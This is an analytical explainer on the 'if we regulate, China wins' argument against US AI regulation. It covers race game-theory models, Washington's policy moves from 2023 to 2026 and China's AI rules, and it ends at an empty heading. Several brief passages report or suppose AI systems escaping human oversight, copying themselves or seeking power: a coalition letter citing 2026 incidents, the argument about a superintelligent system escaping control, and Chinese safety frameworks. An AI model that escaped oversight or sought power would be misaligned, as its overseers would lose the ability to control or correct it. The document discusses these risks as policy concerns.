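# "If we regulate, China wins": the competition argument against US AI regulation

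## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to hold?

The competition argument against AI regulation in the United States is that safety rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and so give China the lead. Members of Congress, AI companies and the White House have used it. The rules in dispute mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some would only require developers to publish their safety plans, while others would require pre-release review, in which a government or an outside body tests a model before release. Opponents of state rules also use the argument to call for preemption, a federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject.

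In what follows, "the lead" means how many months Chinese models take to match the capability of the best US models. A country can also be ahead on separate measures, such as compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models) or how widely its businesses adopt AI.

In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. American developers lead Chinese ones, but narrowly enough that delay could cost them the lead.
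2. Safety rules would delay American developers by enough to matter.
3. American rules do not bind Chinese developers, and Beijing would not slow its own firms in return.
4. The country that reaches the most advanced AI first can turn a short lead into lasting military and economic power.
5. An authoritarian government with that power would be a greater danger than an American lead won under weak oversight.

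Conclusion: the United States should not impose such rules, at least until its lead is secure.

People can accept this argument and still believe that AI is dangerous. The more powerful the technology, the worse it is to come second, which is why some people who worry a great deal about AI safety accept much of the argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying view the "dominance doctrine". The view relies on a feedback loop in which, once AI systems can do most AI research, the pace of progress depends on how good those systems already are, so whoever is ahead pulls further ahead each month. The paper cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

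### Leaving, or being overtaken

The slogan covers two fears. One is that firms, investors and researchers will leave for countries with laxer rules. The other is that American firms will stay but slow down, and Chinese rivals will overtake them.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites company filings in which OpenAI warned that development would drift to places with little oversight and Anthropic warned that an energy shortage might force American developers overseas. He also cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The same evidence described an exodus to the United States, so it shows America gaining when companies relocate.

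The "China wins" argument depends on Chinese laboratories overtaking American ones, because an American laboratory would gain little by moving to China. Public AI services there still face security assessments and algorithm filings, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes. The laboratory would also face US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, above all to China. These controls have raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development there, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The US loosened them in January 2026, but exports of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 still need case-by-case approval. American companies also have far more capital and compute than their Chinese peers, and Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2026) predicts that this advantage will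 hold whatever regulations emerge. A laboratory that moved would give up much of that advantage.

It is easier to imagine a developer moving to Dubai or London than to China. Such a move would be a loss for the United States but not a victory for China, and a rule that applies to every model sold in America would still cover the models the developer sold there.

### The three things that must hold together

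Abiri describes the overtaking version as a bet that a country can "win first and tidy up later". He argues that the bet succeeds only if a lead gained by speed lasts, rules cause enough delay to matter, and being first adds more security than weak oversight takes away.

Those who expect a lead to last point to the cost of data centres, export controls, and customers' difficulty in switching platforms. Abiri replies that training gets cheaper every year, researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs, and many developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. His record of how quickly rivals caught up is good evidence about the past, but it cannot settle whether automated research would break the pattern, as the dominance doctrine predicts.

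Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds an industry up. The median US review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress funded the reviewers and set them deadlines. A British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. Both figures compare faster review with slower review, rather than with no review, so they show that the design of a review greatly affects the length of the delay, but not that good design eliminates it.

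### The race to the bottom

Governments engage in regulatory competition when they take rival governments' rules for firms into account in setting their own. It becomes a race to the bottom if each weakens its rules for fear of the others and all end up worse off. A two-country table shows how this can happen even if neither government acts foolishly. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and the American payoff comes first.

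| | China regulates | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US regulates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China regulates, the United States scores 3 if it also regulates and 4 if it doesn't. If China doesn't regulate, the United States scores 0 if it regulates and 1 if it doesn't. The United States therefore scores higher by not regulating, whatever China does. China faces the same scores, so the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by regulating.

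Suppose that haste raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both countries, and that this risk cuts the lone deregulator's payoff from 4 to 2. The United States now does better by regulating if China regulates (3 rather than 2), but still does better by not regulating if China doesn't (1 rather than 0). The risk of a shared accident would lower the 1 and the 0 too, but subtracting two points from each leaves their order unchanged. Each government now wants to regulate if the other does, a situation game theorists call a coordination game, or a stag hunt.

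In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game. In their model, two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Arriving first is worth *A* and arriving second is worth *B*. A cautious country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a hasty one, so haste against a cautious rival gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the harm from the shared risk, and a coordination game if the gain is smaller. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the change happens when the harm equals 2. The model assumes that both governments see the risks the same way, which is a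 strong assumption for Washington and Beijing.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, treats the accident as a catastrophe. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm of catastrophe, and *q* the chance that the winner's system causes it. Racing alone beats a mutual pause only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to China. It is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad.

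In both versions of the table, an American official who is sure that China will not regulate does better by deregulating, but the remedy differs. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise from Beijing is worthless without enforcement, because China does better by breaking it. If the game is one of coordination, the United States has reason enough to restrain its own developers once it has good evidence that China is doing the same, and the hard part is getting that evidence.

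*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; published in a journal in 2020) presents a model of when regulation helps. Developers race in pairs toward a prize. Careful developers spend resources on safety and move at speed 1, while careless ones move at a faster speed *s* but lose everything with probability *p*. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing better. When the prize is close, the group benefits from care if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but developers tend to choose care unprompted only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For *s* = 1.5, those thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where a rule requiring care leaves everyone better off. Below 0.33 the rule does more harm than good, and above 0.78 it is unnecessary because developers already tend to choose care. When the prize is far off, developers can be too careful, and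 encouraging risk raises welfare.

Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this result because it identifies cases in which rules do harm. But the thresholds depend on how much faster a developer can move by cutting corners. If the gain is only 10%, the dilemma zone begins at a risk of 0.09. The less safety slows developers down, the smaller the risk needed to justify requiring it. The model also includes only losses to the racers, so counting harm to the public would lower the threshold further. However, its case for regulation assumes that the regulator can control every racer, and Congress cannot regulate Chinese developers.

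### How much lead a delay uses up

The effect of a rule on the lead depends on more than the delay it causes, because followers who copy the leader are held up as well. An illustrative formula keeps track of this:

**remaining lead = *L* − (1 − *f*)*d* + *c***

*L* is the present lead in months and *d* is the delay that rules impose on US firms. The share of that delay passed on to followers is *f*, and *c* is any new delay on the Chinese side, for instance from stricter rules in Beijing. With a lead of six months and *c* = 0, the formula gives:

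| Delay to US firms | No delay passed on (*f* = 0) | Half passed on (*f* = 0.5) | Most passed on (*f* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 months | 5.5 months | 5.8 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 5.4 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 3 months | 4.8 months |
| 12 months | China 6 months ahead | 0 | 3.6 months |

Followers copy published research and open-weight models. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early reply to the competition argument, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held that Chinese language models relied heavily on American research and technology, according to the summary in CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. That would make *f* high. Chinese laboratories have since developed more methods of their own, which lowers *f*. Abiri's example is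 DeepSeek, which got strong results from restricted chips by using them more efficiently.

It also matters whether the delays accumulate. If a review holds each model back for a month while the developer carries on training the next one, releases stay about a month behind where they would have been. A rule that slowed research by a tenth would add more than a month of delay every year.

A small lead helps both sides of the dispute. It is easily lost, as the bottom row shows, but it also provides little security, because if Chinese models match American ones after six months anyway, any security from the lead lasts six months. Critics have therefore had to change their argument. Toner thought fears of China overtaking the US were overblown because China was well behind, and *Regulate or Compete?*, an older forum survey of the debate, similarly judged the lead large enough to allow guardrails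 even if they stifled innovation. Abiri argues that leads disappear too quickly to be worth a sacrifice. A critic can't hold both positions about the same lead. Supporters have a similar problem, because they need China to be close enough to overtake the US now but unable to catch up later. That makes sense only if something like automated research is about to make leads harder to close.

### Does being first make a country safer?

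Supporters begin with what a rival would do with the advantage. Aschenbrenner fears that a government with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but calls this fear reasonable. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a healthy lead can use some of those months for extra safety work at the critical moment, while a country that is level or behind has no time to spare. The leader can then offer rivals a deal from a position of strength.

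The first reply is that a spy can erase the US lead by stealing a finished model. Abiri points to a 2023 breach that exposed internal details of OpenAI's work, and to the leak of Meta's LLaMA model that year. Copying also erases the lead, but more slowly. A rule that made developers guard their models would slow them somewhat but help protect the lead.

The risk of accidents does not depend on which country is ahead. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country has won if the first superintelligent system escapes its makers' control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the technology would give one state a decisive military advantage, as supporters assume, that state's rivals have strong reason to attack before it arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that the main benefit of racing, keeping an adversary from dominance, is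 an equally good reason for cooperation or deterrence.

Security specialists disagree about the effects of an AI race. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could stabilize relations between the powers, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition invites disaster. James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, coming second would be less harmful than the argument's supporters fear, and coming first would be less valuable.

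These replies are strong arguments against an all-out race, but most rules proposed in the United States involve much less than a choice between racing and stopping. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 1% and the risk of Chinese dominance at 30% can consistently prefer speed. Abiri's historical models of successful restraint don't refute that view either. The Chemical Weapons Convention bound many countries at once, so it supports an agreement with China better than rules the United States adopts alone.

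Aschenbrenner's own point, that a lead is valuable because a country can use part of it for safety, is harder for opponents of regulation to reconcile with their position. If he is right, a rule that requires a month of testing is one way to use the lead, and the disagreement is about when to use it and how much of it to use. Waiting also has risks, because theft or copying could erase the lead before the country uses it.

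## Who has used the argument in Washington, and what did it achieve?

### 2023 and 2024: a warning attached to a request for rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He wanted a new federal agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Developers would have to pass safety tests before releasing a model and submit to independent audits. He suggested setting the threshold by compute or, preferably, by a model's capabilities, with lighter rules for start-ups and open-source developers. Senator Peter Welch then asked what could go wrong with such an agency. Altman first answered that it might slow American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress".

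Altman was describing a danger in a federal rule that he wanted Congress to write. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument that July. In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He said his company built the technology anyway because giving it up in the United States would "simply hand over its power" to adversaries. But he did not use this argument to oppose slowing AI down. He wanted Congress to make every new model pass safety tests before release, and he accepted that a substantial slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". He also thought that a lead made regulation easier, because securing the supply of chips would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies".

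Other researchers had called for a pause in AI development that spring. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, dismissed the idea on commercial grounds, comparing the industry to a gold rush (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). When he asked about rivals, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, just back from China, replied that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat and that Chinese laboratories were mostly building inferior copies.

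President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was much milder than either executive had requested. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model.

The main fight of 2024 was over a state bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits, and would have let the state sue them. OpenAI opposed it, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California and arguing that frontier safety was a federal matter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting in his veto message that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings.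 Competition with China may have influenced some of the bill's opponents, but it was not the reason Newsom gave.

### January to March 2025: the revocation and the requests that followed

Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. A week later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited R1 to defend the revocation, writing that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

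DeepSeek is unlikely to have prompted the repeal, because Republicans had already promised it in their July 2024 platform. They argued that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Sacks gave a new justification for the repeal after Trump had made it. He also did not show that the order had slowed anyone down, which would be hard to prove because the order mainly required reporting.

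Order 14179, signed three days after the revocation, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan (text in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He was mainly criticising European rules. He brought up authoritarian governments to warn other countries against buying their subsidised technology, which was a point more about whose technology countries adopt than about who leads in AI. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

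The White House asked the public what the action plan should contain, and the leading developers replied in March. All of them invoked American leadership in AI, but they asked for different things.

| | State AI laws | Federal oversight | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Relief for companies that cooperate with the federal government | Voluntary partnership | Keep controls on China, open more friendly markets |
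| **Google** | Preemption of laws on frontier models | Rules by sector, no broad disclosure duties | Ease burdens on US cloud companies |
| **Anthropic** | No request for preemption | More government testing for national-security risks | Tighten controls |

OpenAI came closest to making the argument in its pure form. It wanted a policy that "neutralizes potential PRC benefit" (PRC is the People's Republic of China) from burdensome state laws. It used the same reasoning about copyright, arguing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not. Anthropic was just as worried about China but concluded that Washington should test models more and allow fewer chip sales, so fear of China does not by itself lead to deregulation.

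### May to July 2025: the attempt to stop state laws

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing in May 2025 called "Winning the AI Race". In opening remarks quoted by PBS, he said that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that the United States faced "a fork in the road" between the American tradition of entrepreneurial freedom and European-style control.

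Altman testified again two years after asking for a licensing agency. He told Cruz that America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time" (Fortune, 2025). He now wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Tech Policy Press reported that when asked whether the government's standards institute should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it", but allowed that it could help. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. On that measure, a rule that delayed a frontier model by a month would matter less than price or customers' trust.

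Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified against state AI laws before a House subcommittee the same month. In *Adam Thierer Testimony* he counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in the first five months of 2025. He argued that a founder facing hundreds of conflicting definitions and compliance duties would struggle to start a company, and that this would "undercut our nation's efforts to stay ahead of China". He asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI regulation, a "learning period" during which existing law on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still apply.

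Thierer's strongest evidence came from Democrats. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed a major AI law and then asked Congress to override it. But Thierer's testimony is much stronger on what it would cost small firms to comply with fifty sets of state rules than on China. Most of the bills he counted did not concern frontier models, and he did not estimate how far any of them would set American developers back. The companies competing with DeepSeek at the frontier could also afford compliance lawyers more easily than the "entrepreneur sitting in a dorm room" whom the moratorium was meant to protect.

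Later that month the House passed Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium, by one vote. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium, because the bill was mostly about taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have opposed it. In the Senate, Cruz tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

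The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once a compromise had collapsed. Still, the competition argument had failed to keep even a Republican majority united. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the amendment, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could imitate. Republican governors and attorneys general objected to losing their powers. They could all object without disputing any claim about China, because these harms have little to do with who builds the best model first.

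In a mid-2025 essay that Axios summarised, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called the argument a "fraud" that companies kept up for profit. He had watched Altman and others embrace regulation in his office and then drop it once Trump returned to power. Murphy also wanted America to win the AI market, but thought it needed regulation to do so.

Altman's two appearances fit Murphy's account but do not prove it. Altman named the China risk in 2023, when doing so did not obviously benefit him, and by 2025 DeepSeek had given him more reason to worry. A company can also profit from a true argument. The charge of bad faith is a reason to ask for evidence of how much a rule would slow American developers, and neither Altman nor Thierer gave any.

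### The Action Plan, the order against state laws and the campaign money

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan instructed agencies to look for federal rules that hindered AI and to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding AI-related funds, but it left states free to pass "prudent" laws. On China, it called for stricter enforcement of export controls and for resistance to Chinese influence in international standards bodies. It also assigned CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks. The administration therefore used the rivalry to justify some oversight as well as less regulation.

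After Congress again declined to override state laws that autumn, Trump issued Order 14365 in December 2025. It describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and holds that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. Because a president cannot repeal a state law by order, it set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. It also asked Congress to preempt state laws, but exempted child-safety laws from that request. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, gives the purpose as protecting innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". This is the patchwork argument, which does not depend on competition with China.

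Meanwhile, the industry prepared for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By the end of the year, it reported raising $125 million. Meta set up its own super PACs. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

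Leading the Future emphasized China in its statements to the press. At its launch it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a state bill on frontier safety, and its leaders warned that such laws would help China win. But the advertisements it aimed at voters in his district focused on his past work for the software company Palantir and that company's contracts with immigration enforcement. The choice suggests that the group's strategists considered China a better argument for politicians and donors than for voters. It also means that the result of such a race is weak evidence of whether the public accepts the argument.

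### June 2026: the White House adopts a form of review

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on pre-release review of AI models, a kind of federal oversight his administration had been expected to resist. Under Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and one clause bars using the order as authority for any compulsory licence or permit.

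*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) traces an earlier version of the order partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had judged too dangerous for public release. The American model's skill at hacking moved the administration towards review, but concern about competition had the opposite effect. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. An earlier draft had also included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

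This is the best-documented case of the argument affecting a federal safety measure. Trump gave the reason himself, and a delay followed directly. Competition with China may also partly explain the cut from 90 days to 30, but companies had commercial reasons to want a shorter wait. The argument did not prevent the review. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year", Eastern Mirror reported.

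### September to December 2026: against a slowdown, for voluntary audits

In September, officials began using the argument against a slowdown of AI development itself, which Amodei had proposed and Altman and Elon Musk had echoed. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost America its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Qi (2026) cites Reuters for both remarks in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

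Johnson's two statements need separate support. Even if a moratorium would surrender the US lead, it doesn't follow that companies should police themselves, because compulsory audits wouldn't stop anyone from training a model. Amodei took the concern about losing the lead seriously and called it the "toughest dilemma" in his own proposal.

Pressure for binding rules came from other sources. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory federal standards and independent audits, and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited whistleblower accounts and that summer's incidents of AI systems escaping human oversight.

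On 29 September Trump announced a new executive order and an accord with six companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump also announced that he was renaming AI "Super Intelligence" and that he supported more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, Robles (2026) wrote in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

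Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vance, Bessent and Sacks, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-October the force was telling laboratories to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

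In December the six companies agreed on dates with the task force. By 31 December each is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have independent board members review its compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

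In 2023 Altman asked for independent audits as part of a licensing law, and the companies have now accepted audits without such a law. Competition with China is one possible reason no law was required, and Johnson's remarks show that it mattered to Republican leaders. But an administration that generally prefers deals to regulation might have done the same anyway.

### The bills in Congress

Three serious bills on frontier models were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

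| Bill | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | Distinctive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

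The SAFE AI Act conflicts most directly with the competition argument. It would let CAISI hold a company to a set rate of progress, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. If the "dominance doctrine" is right about automated research, that power could set the US back more than any period of testing. The Act is also the only one of the three drafts with a Republican backer, Maloy. Most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

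None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", because eighteen months earlier the House had voted to suspend such laws for a decade. Companies are still trying to shape the outcome, and in October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and blamed the company's business interests.

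The lack of a federal AI law is weak evidence that the competition argument worked, because Congress was just as slow after the July 2023 hearing, where hardly anyone made that argument. Blumenthal closed the hearing by speaking of "bipartisan unanimity" that the federal government had to act. Russell had just told him that China was not especially close, and the head of a leading laboratory was asking for compulsory tests, but no law followed. In the summer of 2026, eleven AI bills cleared committee, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

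## Does China regulate AI less than the United States does?

China had had binding rules on AI for almost three years when David Sacks complained that Biden had never asked whether China would accept similar limits. Chinese regulators screen public chatbots before launch, which no American government does. They have done much less about the dangers that prompted most American safety bills, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes its developer's control.

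### What Chinese law requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, writes most of the rules. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They let users switch off personalised feeds, and they forbid unfair pricing based on a customer's habits. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launching.

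The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover chatbots and image generators offered to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for what their models produce, which must respect "core socialist values" and not incite subversion. The measures exempt research and models a company uses only in-house.

Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. In 2026 the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

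China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026 with a clause on AI that created no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. China still had no unified national AI law in November 2026, when a planning official promised to speed up work on one (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)).

China addresses frontier AI risks mainly in documents without the force of law. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a 2024 safety framework drawn up under the CAC's guidance warned that future AI might copy itself and seek power. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. In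 an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng described the framework as non-mandatory but a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. Guidelines issued in May 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, ask developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour.

### One chatbot's route to the public

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot built on its own model. The figures below come from TC260's 2024 requirements, which a 2025 national standard builds on.

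1. The company checks its training data. Staff read a sample of at least 4,000 items, and the company drops any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It tests the model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Some of the latter concern China's political system and history, so a chatbot can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.
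3. The company submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs tests of its own and passes the application to Beijing.
4. If the CAC approves, the company receives a filing number, displays it and launches. It also files details of the algorithm under the 2022 rules.

Officials call this a filing, but it works like a licence, because the company can't lawfully open the service to the public without it. A business that builds an app on an approved model goes through a simpler local registration. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, and breaches of trade secrets and privacy. None of them covers AI helping to make weapons or escaping human control.

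### How long the checks take

Most of the wait for Ernie Bot, the Baidu chatbot usually cited as evidence that Chinese review is slow, was for the government to finish writing the rules. Baidu, a search company, unveiled the chatbot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, five and a half months later, which commentators often round up to six. The Interim Measures took effect only on 15 August, and Baidu had its approval about two weeks after that. The case illustrates the delay regulatory uncertainty can cause, but it is a poor estimate of how long a review takes once the procedure exists.

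Later models have reportedly won approval in weeks. The number of registered services rose from 302 at the end of 2024 to more than 700 a year later, or more than one approval a day. These totals don't show how long each applicant waited, and the CAC's public lists give approval dates but not application dates, so the reports of quick approval are hard to check.

### The comparison with American state laws

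Federal pre-release review is voluntary, so the binding American rules on frontier models are state laws. As of December 2026, only California's SB 53 is in force, having taken effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. RAISE also requires large developers to publish safety plans. The Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

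| | China | US states |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-release checks** | Regulators test public services and can refuse them | No government approval; developers publish their own safety plans |
| **Incident reporting** | Serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours | Critical safety incidents within 15 days in California (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) and 72 hours in New York |
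| **Catastrophic risk** | Non-binding frameworks and guidelines | Binding duty on large developers to have a plan |
| **Whistleblowers** | Users can report violations; no specific protection for AI employees | California protects employees who report catastrophic risks |
| **Penalties** | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cybersecurity cases | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York |

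The American laws are not especially demanding. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's CSET told a congressional commission in April 2026 that California and New York make only "generic demands for incident reporting and abstract cyber defenses" (Lohn 2026, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He also thought the companies covered by SB 53 could afford to comply.

China does regulate AI, and it is stricter than the United States about launching chatbots, because a Chinese regulator can stop a launch and an American one can't. It is not stricter about catastrophic risk. The Interim Measures wouldn't apply to a Chinese laboratory that built a dangerous model and used it only in-house, whereas California requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state regular summaries. Supporters of the competition argument expect the decisive advances to come from automated research,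 which is a form of internal use, the area Chinese law covers least.

The gap is in legal force more than in awareness. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that TC260's framework recognises both weapons assistance and loss of control as risks, and calls for guidelines on catastrophic risks. However, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low concern because it seemed unlikely soon.

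### Strict on paper, lenient in practice?

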